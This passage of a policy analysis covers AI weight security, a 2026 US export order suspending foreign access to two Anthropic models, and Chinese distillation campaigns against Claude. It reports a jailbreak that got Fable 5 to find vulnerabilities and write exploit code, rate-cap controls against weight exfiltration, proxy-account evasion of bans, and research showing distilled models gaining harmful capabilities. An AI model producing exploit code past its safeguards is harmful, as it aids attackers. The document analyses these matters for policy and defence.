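| Published for anyone to download | No licence | No entry for weights | Licence needed, almost automatic |
| Hosted at home for foreign users | No licence | No entry for weights | No licence |
| Installed on the developer's own server in Brazil | No licence if the server meets security standards | No entry for weights | Licence needed, with easier approval |

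Both countries treated the sale to the bank most strictly, although it gives the model to only one identifiable customer. Publication gives it to everyone, including people whom neither government would ever license. Open models have real benefits, but those benefits do not make a published copy any safer than a sold one. The exemption makes more sense as a judgement about which developers will publish. A control on private transfers covers most of what matters if the strongest models stay private for commercial reasons, but much less if a leading developer decides to publish.

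A criminal in Brazil who asks a hosted model for help with a cyberattack meets the same filters whether the server is in Virginia or São Paulo. Moving the weights does change who might steal or seize them. The American rule treated the two locations differently for that reason. Its security standards for overseas storage were a sensible response to that risk, but they did not address whether the provider should answer the criminal's request.

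If a developer installs a model on a customer's server, such as a bank's, and hands over control, it has in effect sold the customer the file. The Chinese draft reflects this by reserving its easier licence for lower-risk arrangements such as a company's own cloud. The American rule reached much the same result with a test based on where the company receiving the weights had its headquarters.

### Theft and the security of weights

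A licence requirement constrains a company that exports a model openly, but a hacker who copies the weights or an employee who smuggles them out on a drive will not apply for a licence. Prosecutors could add an export charge if they caught the thief, but laws on computer crime and trade secrets already cover the theft. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. The case concerned documents about chips and software rather than weights, and Google had lost control of the documents years before the verdict.

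Export law can do more to prevent theft if it makes security a condition of moving weights legally. The AI Diffusion Rule did this for overseas data centres. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the conditions in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Operators first had to meet the US government's standard for cloud services that hold highly sensitive data, and have an outside assessor check compliance every year. They had to keep the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data. They also had to run a programme against insider threats, screen anyone allowed into the data centre unescorted, and deny such access to people who had worked for the Chinese government or military. The rule also set requirements for the building, such as no windows in the server area.

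The most specific condition relied on the size of the weights file. Operators had to cap each connection to the weights at the data rate needed for legitimate purposes. If someone could still extract the whole model through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, carefully reviewed API. If the weights take up two terabytes, copying them in six months requires only about 127 kilobytes a second, slower than most home internet connections. A busy service could send that much text to its users, so operators would need to check what was leaving as well as cap the rate.

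The rule's security requirements for model weights were the most detailed that the US government had written into export law. They did not apply to a laboratory that kept its weights in the United States and exported nothing, although a thief would most likely look first on the laboratory's own network. The requirements were due to take effect on 15 January 2026, but the Commerce Department had stopped enforcing the rule eight months earlier.

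Outsiders know little about how well laboratories protect their weights. Bengio and colleagues' report identifies no publicly confirmed theft, but thefts could have gone unreported, since a successful thief has every reason to stay quiet and the victim might not notice. Companies' descriptions of their security suggest that they expect to stop only some attackers. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its most capable model at the time, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It designed these protections to resist criminal groups and most other attackers, but did not promise to stop a sophisticated insider or a government that targeted the company specifically, the thieves who matter most for an export control on weights.

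Other laws now cover developers' own security, though loosely. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they protect unreleased weights, but it lets each company choose the level of protection. It also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so a company could have no duty under that law to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model.

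## The US order against access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American and Chinese controls on model weights left foreigners free to use hosted models. In June 2026, however, the US Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, although users of a hosted model never receive its weights. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was legal.

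### From voluntary review to a licence requirement

On 2 June the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to work with the government before releasing powerful models. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, federal agencies would screen selected models for up to 30 days before release, and a new AI cybersecurity clearinghouse would coordinate the work. The framework for these reviews was due on 1 August. The order explicitly states that it does not create mandatory licensing.

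Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main demand. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. It risked civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. "Foreign person" covers foreign companies and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so it included some of Anthropic's employees in the United States.

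The requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. He let a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, and let Anthropic's foreign staff work with it again. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5, the version for the general public, remained unavailable.

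OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had requested the limited release, which it described as a short-term step. The process was still formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that clashed with the government over a release.

Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised to give government testers early access to future models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to take part in the new clearinghouse. Many of the cyber-defenders who had used Mythos 5, including all those abroad, were still waiting to regain access.

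### What prompted the order

The dispute began at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly raised the matter with senior officials. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) also summarises reports that officials were concerned about unauthorised Chinese access.

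Lutnick's letter gave no reasons. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, defended the order publicly. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak it had reviewed exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code.

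Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but the claim is specific, and officials who had Amazon's report could have checked it. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic added a classifier to block the technique. That decision is consistent with either account, because Sacks had said officials wanted the flaw fixed. Anthropic also said that researchers at Commerce's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

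Some observers suspected a political motive. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company keeps calling its product a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*).

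### When using a model counts as an export

American export rules apply to goods, software and technology. Exporting usually means sending or taking one of these out of the country. But if a company releases technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law also treats that as an export to the person's home country, called a deemed export.

Releasing technology here means revealing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS, Commerce's export control agency, explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

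Suppose a Canadian engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to explain an error in her code. She receives only text, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has exported the model. If she moves to Seattle and asks again, she still learns nothing about the weights or the architecture, so it is hard to call this a release either.

Commerce had a better case for controlling what Anthropic's foreign employees could do, since some of them work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein points out that weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. He adds that a control on the weights could shut out the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

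BIS had considered similar questions in three advisory opinions, which are written replies to companies that ask how the rules apply to them. The earliest (BIS 2009) concerned companies that rent out computing power over the internet. BIS concluded that the service was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality.

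Under the opinion, a provider might still be exporting if it sent customers non-public software or technical instructions for using the service. It also needed a licence if it knew its service would directly help someone develop missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Export law could therefore already cover a service, but only if the provider knew of such a use.

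The 2011 opinion concerned foreign technicians who maintained a cloud company's servers and could see customers' controlled data. According to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, BIS decided that employing them was not a deemed export of the customers' data. The company might still need a licence to let them see other controlled software or technology. The opinion is therefore little help to an AI developer whose foreign staff handle the weights.

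BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) offers the closest comparison to a hosted model. It dealt with programs that customers use online without downloading. BIS found no export of software, even when a foreign government used restricted encryption software on an American server. But it added that there "may be export of technology" in such cases, and did not explain when.

These opinions do not bind the government as a statute would. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) warned clients that each opinion depended on its own facts. But companies had relied on them to build international businesses, and BIS still had all three on its website in June 2026. Lutnick did not explain the change, though courts usually expect an agency to explain why it is abandoning a settled position.

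### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a military intelligence regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. BIS does this through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

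Both powers concern exports and transfers, so Commerce can rely on them only if using a hosted model counts as an export or transfer. The military intelligence rule is also an odd basis for a ban that covered the Canadian engineer. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that worry to impose a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world.

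Four members of Congress from both parties questioned Lutnick about this on 18 June in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether he had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had similar abilities. The appeals panel in *Bernstein* had objected to similarly open-ended discretion in encryption licensing.

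Commerce did not rely on 4E091, the unenforced control on weights, which did not cover API access.

### Arguments that might rescue the order

Commerce could argue that access amounts to release because of distillation. If a foreign company can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, Anthropic gives away some of the model's abilities along with the answers. Anthropic itself had complained about this for months.

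The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Skilled programmers can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, the form a computer runs, but the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why a model's answers to questions should count as a release when handing over a whole program does not.

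The comparison is less useful for customers abroad, because sending them object code is an ordinary export. But those customers receive the program, unlike Fable 5's users. The distillation argument would also apply to nearly every hosted model and every user, even someone who asks only a few questions a day and so cannot distil anything. It would better support a limit on bulk use than a ban on access.

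Rozenshtein raises a more promising argument, that individual answers can count as technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and they control some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 explained to a foreign user how to build such a tool, the explanation might itself be controlled technology. Anthropic would clearly have released it, because the user would have read it. The 2014 opinion allows for this argument, since it says technology can be exported even when software is not.

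This argument addresses the actual danger, but it justifies controlling only the dangerous answers. A summary of a court judgment, for example, is not technology for cyberattacks. Lutnick's letter covered two entire models, and he didn't specify which controlled items their answers might help produce. To ban all foreign access on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, a point on which Anthropic and the government disagreed.

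Lutnick did not cite the sanctions statute, although the Treasury already uses sanctions law to bar some cloud services for Russia. Congress has exempted "informational materials" from that statute, which might protect a model's answers. Overall, the order had a plausible legal basis for employees who handled the weights and a weak one for ordinary users.

### The lawsuit and the bill in Congress

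Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export and sanctions statutes, and that the model and its outputs were informational materials.

Legion dropped the case once access returned. A lawyer at Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, said that other companies still face "the same threat of arbitrary disruption" (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The government did not have to defend its interpretation in court and could use it again.

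Congress could settle whether export controls cover remote access. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the order. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, said existing law did not apply physical export controls to remote access. He was targeting Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips through the cloud because they cannot buy them.

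The wording of the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* is much broader than that. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Weights on a server could be such an item. The Secretary would have to inform two congressional committees of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

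Under such a law, Commerce could have defended the June order much more easily. The House thought a new law was necessary, which suggests that Commerce lacked this power in June, although legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power an agency already has. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and in late June its supporters were still campaigning for it.

### The November rule on chips in data centres

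BIS found another way to control remote computing in November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its chip export restrictions.

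The US government can control a service by regulating an artifact the service depends on. A data centre in Malaysia needs American chips to do business, so the US government can attach conditions to the chips that affect whom the data centre serves. Because the licence requirement applies to the chips, BIS did not have to declare that renting out computing power is an export.

The rule applies above a combined total processing performance of 12 million. This measure is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the capacity of data centres linked to work as a single unit, so that an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting one large system between several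 buildings.

The rule can also apply after delivery. If an operator buys chips for local customers and later offers the capacity to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that already served such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or may face restrictions on future chip supplies. BIS also now requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it fears buyers there will pass them on.

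Compliance is much more practical than it was in June, when Anthropic would have had to establish the nationality of every user. A data centre has to know the headquarters of customers large enough to rent hundreds of chips, and it usually has a contract with each of them. A Chinese company could still use a front company, or rent fewer chips from each of several unconnected data centres, though it would then have more trouble training a large model.

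The November rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to train and run their own large models, including models distilled from American ones. It does little about an individual who misuses a hosted model, because a single user's requests use only a tiny fraction of the threshold. It also applies more readily to data centres abroad than to those in the United States, where the chips may never have been exported.

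### What the shutdown achieved

While Fable 5 was off, nobody could misuse or distil it, including people who might have found jailbreaks more serious than Amazon's. British government testers had already made progress towards one in a brief test. But the benefit is hard to measure. Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm, and Lutnick named no attack in his letter that he expected to prevent. If Anthropic's tests were right, anyone who wanted the specific help described in Amazon's report could get it from a weaker model.

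The order may also have made Anthropic act faster. The company trained the new classifier, began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, and promised the government more access. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Officials could probably have obtained the same fix by setting a deadline and having an independent tester check the result. If Sacks was right that Anthropic had refused to act, the deadline would have needed legal force. Anthropic said it supported a statute letting the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process.

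It was odd to include Mythos 5, because Amazon's jailbreak got past cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic had already lifted for that model's users. Turning it off did nothing to fix the jailbreak, but it took away a powerful tool for finding vulnerabilities before attackers did. American defenders on the approved list lost access for two weeks, and foreign ones for longer. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had set back allies' cyber capabilities. Concern about Chinese access might explain why Commerce included Mythos 5, but that would justify checking the list of users rather than excluding every foreigner.

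Nationality was a poor way to identify dangerous users. If Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality, as the letter required, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital's security team lost access.

The shutdown also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models that the US government could not turn off. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available across borders. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the launch as a response to the order, but the order can have influenced only its timing and marketing, because Z.ai cannot have trained the model overnight. Graylin and Rosenwasser also overstate the order's effect when they say that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American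 laboratories out of their own best models. They base this on up to 70% of technical staff being foreign-born, but many of those engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

One letter was enough to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide because Anthropic controlled access to it. If the company had published the weights on 9 June, Commerce could have made it take down its own copy three days later, but could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. The exemption for published software would also have weakened the legal case for controlling those copies. Kimi K2.7, which in Anthropic's tests could do everything described in Amazon's report, stayed available throughout the 18 days.

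## The distillation campaigns against Claude

Even before the June order, Anthropic refused to sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic says Chinese AI laboratories got access anyway through tens of thousands of false accounts and trained their own models on Claude's answers, a method called distillation that doesn't require the model's weights.

### How a student learns from a teacher

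A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, then picks one. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match those probabilities. An algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy:

L = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Here p(x) is the probability the teacher gives to token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token. Suppose the teacher gives "fever" a 60% probability of following "the patient has a", "cough" 30% and "rash" 10%. A student that gives all three equal probability scores about 1.10, using natural logarithms. One that matches the teacher exactly scores 0.90, the lowest possible. The student learns that "cough" was a reasonable alternative, which it could not have learned from the word "fever" alone.

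This method needs the probabilities, which a provider can withhold. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, saw no evidence that Chinese laboratories were getting them from closed American models.

Most developers now use "distillation" for a simpler method, in which they send the teacher prompts, save its answers, and fine-tune the student on the pairs. The formula is the same, except that it assigns all the probability to the token the teacher wrote. Any customer receives enough text to do this. The most valuable text is the reasoning that a leading model writes out before it answers a hard question, because it shows the student how to reach an answer. Many American providers hide this reasoning.

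A developer can also use the teacher as a grader. The student attempts a problem many times, the teacher judges which attempts succeeded, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the student did in those. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that checking 1 + 2 = 3 is easy, but judging whether a large program still works after conversion to another programming language takes a very capable model. The provider has to supply only a score or a short verdict. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it may find solutions that the teacher would not have written.

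Whichever method it uses, the student's developer still needs a good base model and the computing power to train it. Even then, the result is uncertain. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) memo arguing for government action, concedes that a teacher's answers can interact unpredictably with what the student has already learned and do not always improve it.

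### Anthropic's account of the campaigns

Anthropic attributed the 16 million exchanges it reported in February 2026 to three companies: more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and suggest replies about dissidents and party leaders that would pass Chinese censorship. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

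The three companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to American models. One service ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any customer might do. Anthropic grew suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It linked the accounts to companies through IP addresses, shared payment methods and other request metadata, and says it traced some to individual DeepSeek researchers.

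In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) gives totals for five of them, over periods of different lengths, so the table adds a daily average.

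| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, more than | Average per day, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Some laboratories also found ways to collect Claude's answers without inventing the questions. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude over ten days. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Moonshot showed them Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users, and in one case passed on live passwords for a Russian government database. SenseTime, another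 Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up its own proxy service behind a shell company, apparently to harvest its users' conversations.

This account comes from Anthropic, which competes with the laboratories it accuses, and outsiders cannot check the data behind its attributions. On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA also accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Five of the six were on Anthropic's list. The agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

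### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic first detected and banned false accounts, but the proxy services replaced them. It now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all of them together, and it can demand proof of identity from users who show signs of reselling access. It has also made Claude's answers less useful for training. Claude summarises its reasoning, and since the release of Fable 5.1, new API accounts have not been able to alter the earlier parts of a conversation that its reasoning depends on.

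Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that, on early evidence, these methods had cut the data that distillers harvested by 90 to 99%. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company also said distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same range expressed differently. Some legitimate developers had to update their software, and the new classifiers may block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

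Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to Anthropic. A 90% cut would still leave about 300,000 a day, twice the total Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in its February report.

Better safeguards at one company can also push distillation to other companies' models. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills while developing its GLM-5.3 model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff then switched to another American company's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers, because they considered both models' safeguards weaker than Fable's.

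### Why the law on theft fits badly

American politicians and companies often call distillation theft, but American intellectual property law gives them few grounds for a claim. Sokhansanj reviews the possible legal claims. Copyright could protect the software behind Claude, but a distiller never copies that software. It does not protect Claude's answers unless a human contributed enough to count as their author. A company does not use a provider's patented methods just by training on its model's answers. The leading laboratories have not claimed otherwise.

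Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A provider sends ordinary answers to anyone with an account, so it can hardly call them secret. The provider could argue that millions of answers together reveal something no ordinary customer would learn. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a similar claim go ahead against a company accused of collecting insurance quotes in bulk from a public website. But that case involved a private database and alleged copying of code, and Sokhansanj doubts that the ruling extends to distillation.

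In July he thought a trade secret claim would be different if distillers could get at a model's full hidden reasoning, but he saw no evidence that they could. Two months later Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had done so. If that is right, Anthropic has a better trade secret claim over the reasoning than he allowed, since it had encrypted the reasoning and showed users only summaries, but its claim over the ordinary answers is as weak as before.

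The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. A genuine customer who trains a rival model on Claude's answers is in much the same position, having broken the provider's terms without exceeding the access they were given.

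*Van Buren* leaves room to prosecute people who get past a barrier. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of defendants who had entered other people's details to extract protected records from a public website. Anthropic alleges that distillers used stolen API keys and logins, which would be similar conduct. Distillers who returned under new names after a ban also have a weak defence, because they knew the provider had shut them out. The case is less clear against someone who gives a false name once and pays for an ordinary account. CNAS adds that using false credentials could be wire fraud.

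Winning in court would achieve little if the defendants stayed in China, so Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) recommends starting with sanctions. Microsoft had a similar difficulty in December 2024, when it sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to its hosted models. The defendants it named lived in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain.

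The remaining option is contract. American providers generally forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones, and can close an account or sue if a customer breaks the terms. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, so if SenseTime bought its transcripts from a vendor, it had promised Anthropic nothing. Providers have also rarely enforced these terms. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that he knows of only one prominent case before the Chinese campaigns in which a provider restricted a corporate account. Elon Musk said in court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

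### The White House memorandum and the bill in Congress

In memorandum NSTM-4, issued on 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It promised to tell American companies what the government knew about the attackers, develop best practices for defence, and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. It also said that legitimate distillation helps developers make open models.

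The memorandum is a statement of policy and penalises nobody. IAPS's second memo called *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) criticised it for naming no legal powers the government would use, and for ignoring both chip exports and Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres in other countries. The government has since acted on parts of this. The September advisory shared information about the campaigns, and the November rule on foreign data centres restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips, though it was not aimed only at distillation.

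A week before the memorandum, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. It would require the Commerce Department to identify companies in countries of concern that carry out "model extraction attacks", as well as the services that supply false accounts. A committee of officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to export controlled goods to the foreign organisations on this list. The President could also freeze their assets. Commerce would publish a list of attackers, write guidance on defending against attacks and set up a channel for companies to report them voluntarily.

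The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 after a session on 22 April. It had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. In October, members of both parties introduced a narrower bill under which NIST, the federal standards agency, would write guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

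In Taiwan, 何 (2026) reported in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that critics worry H.R. 8283's definition of an attack relies too heavily on breaches of a provider's terms of service. Providers write those terms and can change them at any time, so a private company could in effect decide what the government punishes. The critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list, because most of it would come from the company's American competitors.

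The Entity List may not do much to stop distillation either. CNAS notes that Commerce did not treat API access as an item under its export rules. The June order against Fable 5 departed from that position only briefly. An American provider could therefore still answer a listed company's requests. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Anthropic says the company was distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. Listing mainly makes it harder for a company to buy the chips it needs to train on whatever it has collected.

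CNAS therefore wants the President to declare a national emergency and forbid Americans to provide AI services to named companies. Under Just Security's plan, the government would first add the companies to the Entity List, then block their access to American cloud computing, and freeze their assets only if they continued. The article warns that China could retaliate by restricting rare earths. A ban on services would add legal penalties to Anthropic's existing refusal to provide them, but would not by itself reveal which customers were working for Alibaba.

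CNAS's proposals for sharing information address that problem more directly. A laboratory can spread its requests over several providers so that no provider sees the whole campaign. Amazon, whose cloud service also offers Claude, promises customers not to pass their prompts and answers to the model's developer. Companies also worry that exchanging customer data could violate antitrust or privacy law. CNAS suggests sharing hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts, so that two providers could find a match without revealing the prompts. Sokhansanj, who opposes most new restrictions, also supports legal protection for such cooperation.

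### How much the student gains

The case for stronger action depends partly on whether distillation explains the strength of Chinese models. CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on 6.4 billion tokens. A third of the total in Lambert's estimate would be about 8 to 21 times that amount, although CNAS says it would be orders of magnitude more. DeepSeek's own share of the exchanges would have been less than 4 billion tokens.

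Sokhansanj also points out that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than MiniMax or Moonshot, yet makes some of China's best models. Anthropic's later figure of 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks only partly weakens this argument, because DeepSeek had released a preview of its V4 model in April, before those exchanges. DeepSeek may also have learned from other models. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions too.

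The September figures are harder to dismiss as ordinary industry practice. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as those in Lambert's estimate, they contained between 1.4 and 3.8 trillion tokens, a substantial amount even for a leading model. CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market would not go to this much trouble without some benefit. Their effort is good evidence that distillation helps them, but it does not show how much.

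Measuring distillation's contribution directly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. As CNAS acknowledges, outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is inconclusive. Chinese models do relatively well at science and programming, which are easy to distil, but a company might choose to concentrate on those subjects anyway.

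Lambert thinks the contribution is hard even to define. A developer might use GPT to create examples for a small model that converts PDFs to text, use that model to prepare a huge set of documents, and train a new model on those. It is unclear whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT. Lambert wants providers to stop companies from breaking into hidden reasoning, but he would call such break-ins jailbreaking or abuse rather than distillation. He fears that a campaign against "distillation" will make it legally risky for American researchers to use open Chinese models, or to distil anything themselves.

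Experiments provide clearer evidence about particular skills. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues took four open models that were willing to help with harmful tasks but not very good at them, and trained them on answers from a better-protected frontier model, without jailbreaking it. The open models became more capable and remained willing to help. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, similarly reports from its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the training exchanges contain little about either subject, apparently because its general reasoning has improved.

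### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic says its safeguards do not transfer to a model distilled without its permission. This is certainly true of its classifiers, which stay on its own computers. But developers also train the teacher model itself to refuse some requests, and a student trained on enough of those refusals would presumably learn to refuse too. A distiller, however, has good reason to discard the refusals and keep the useful answers.

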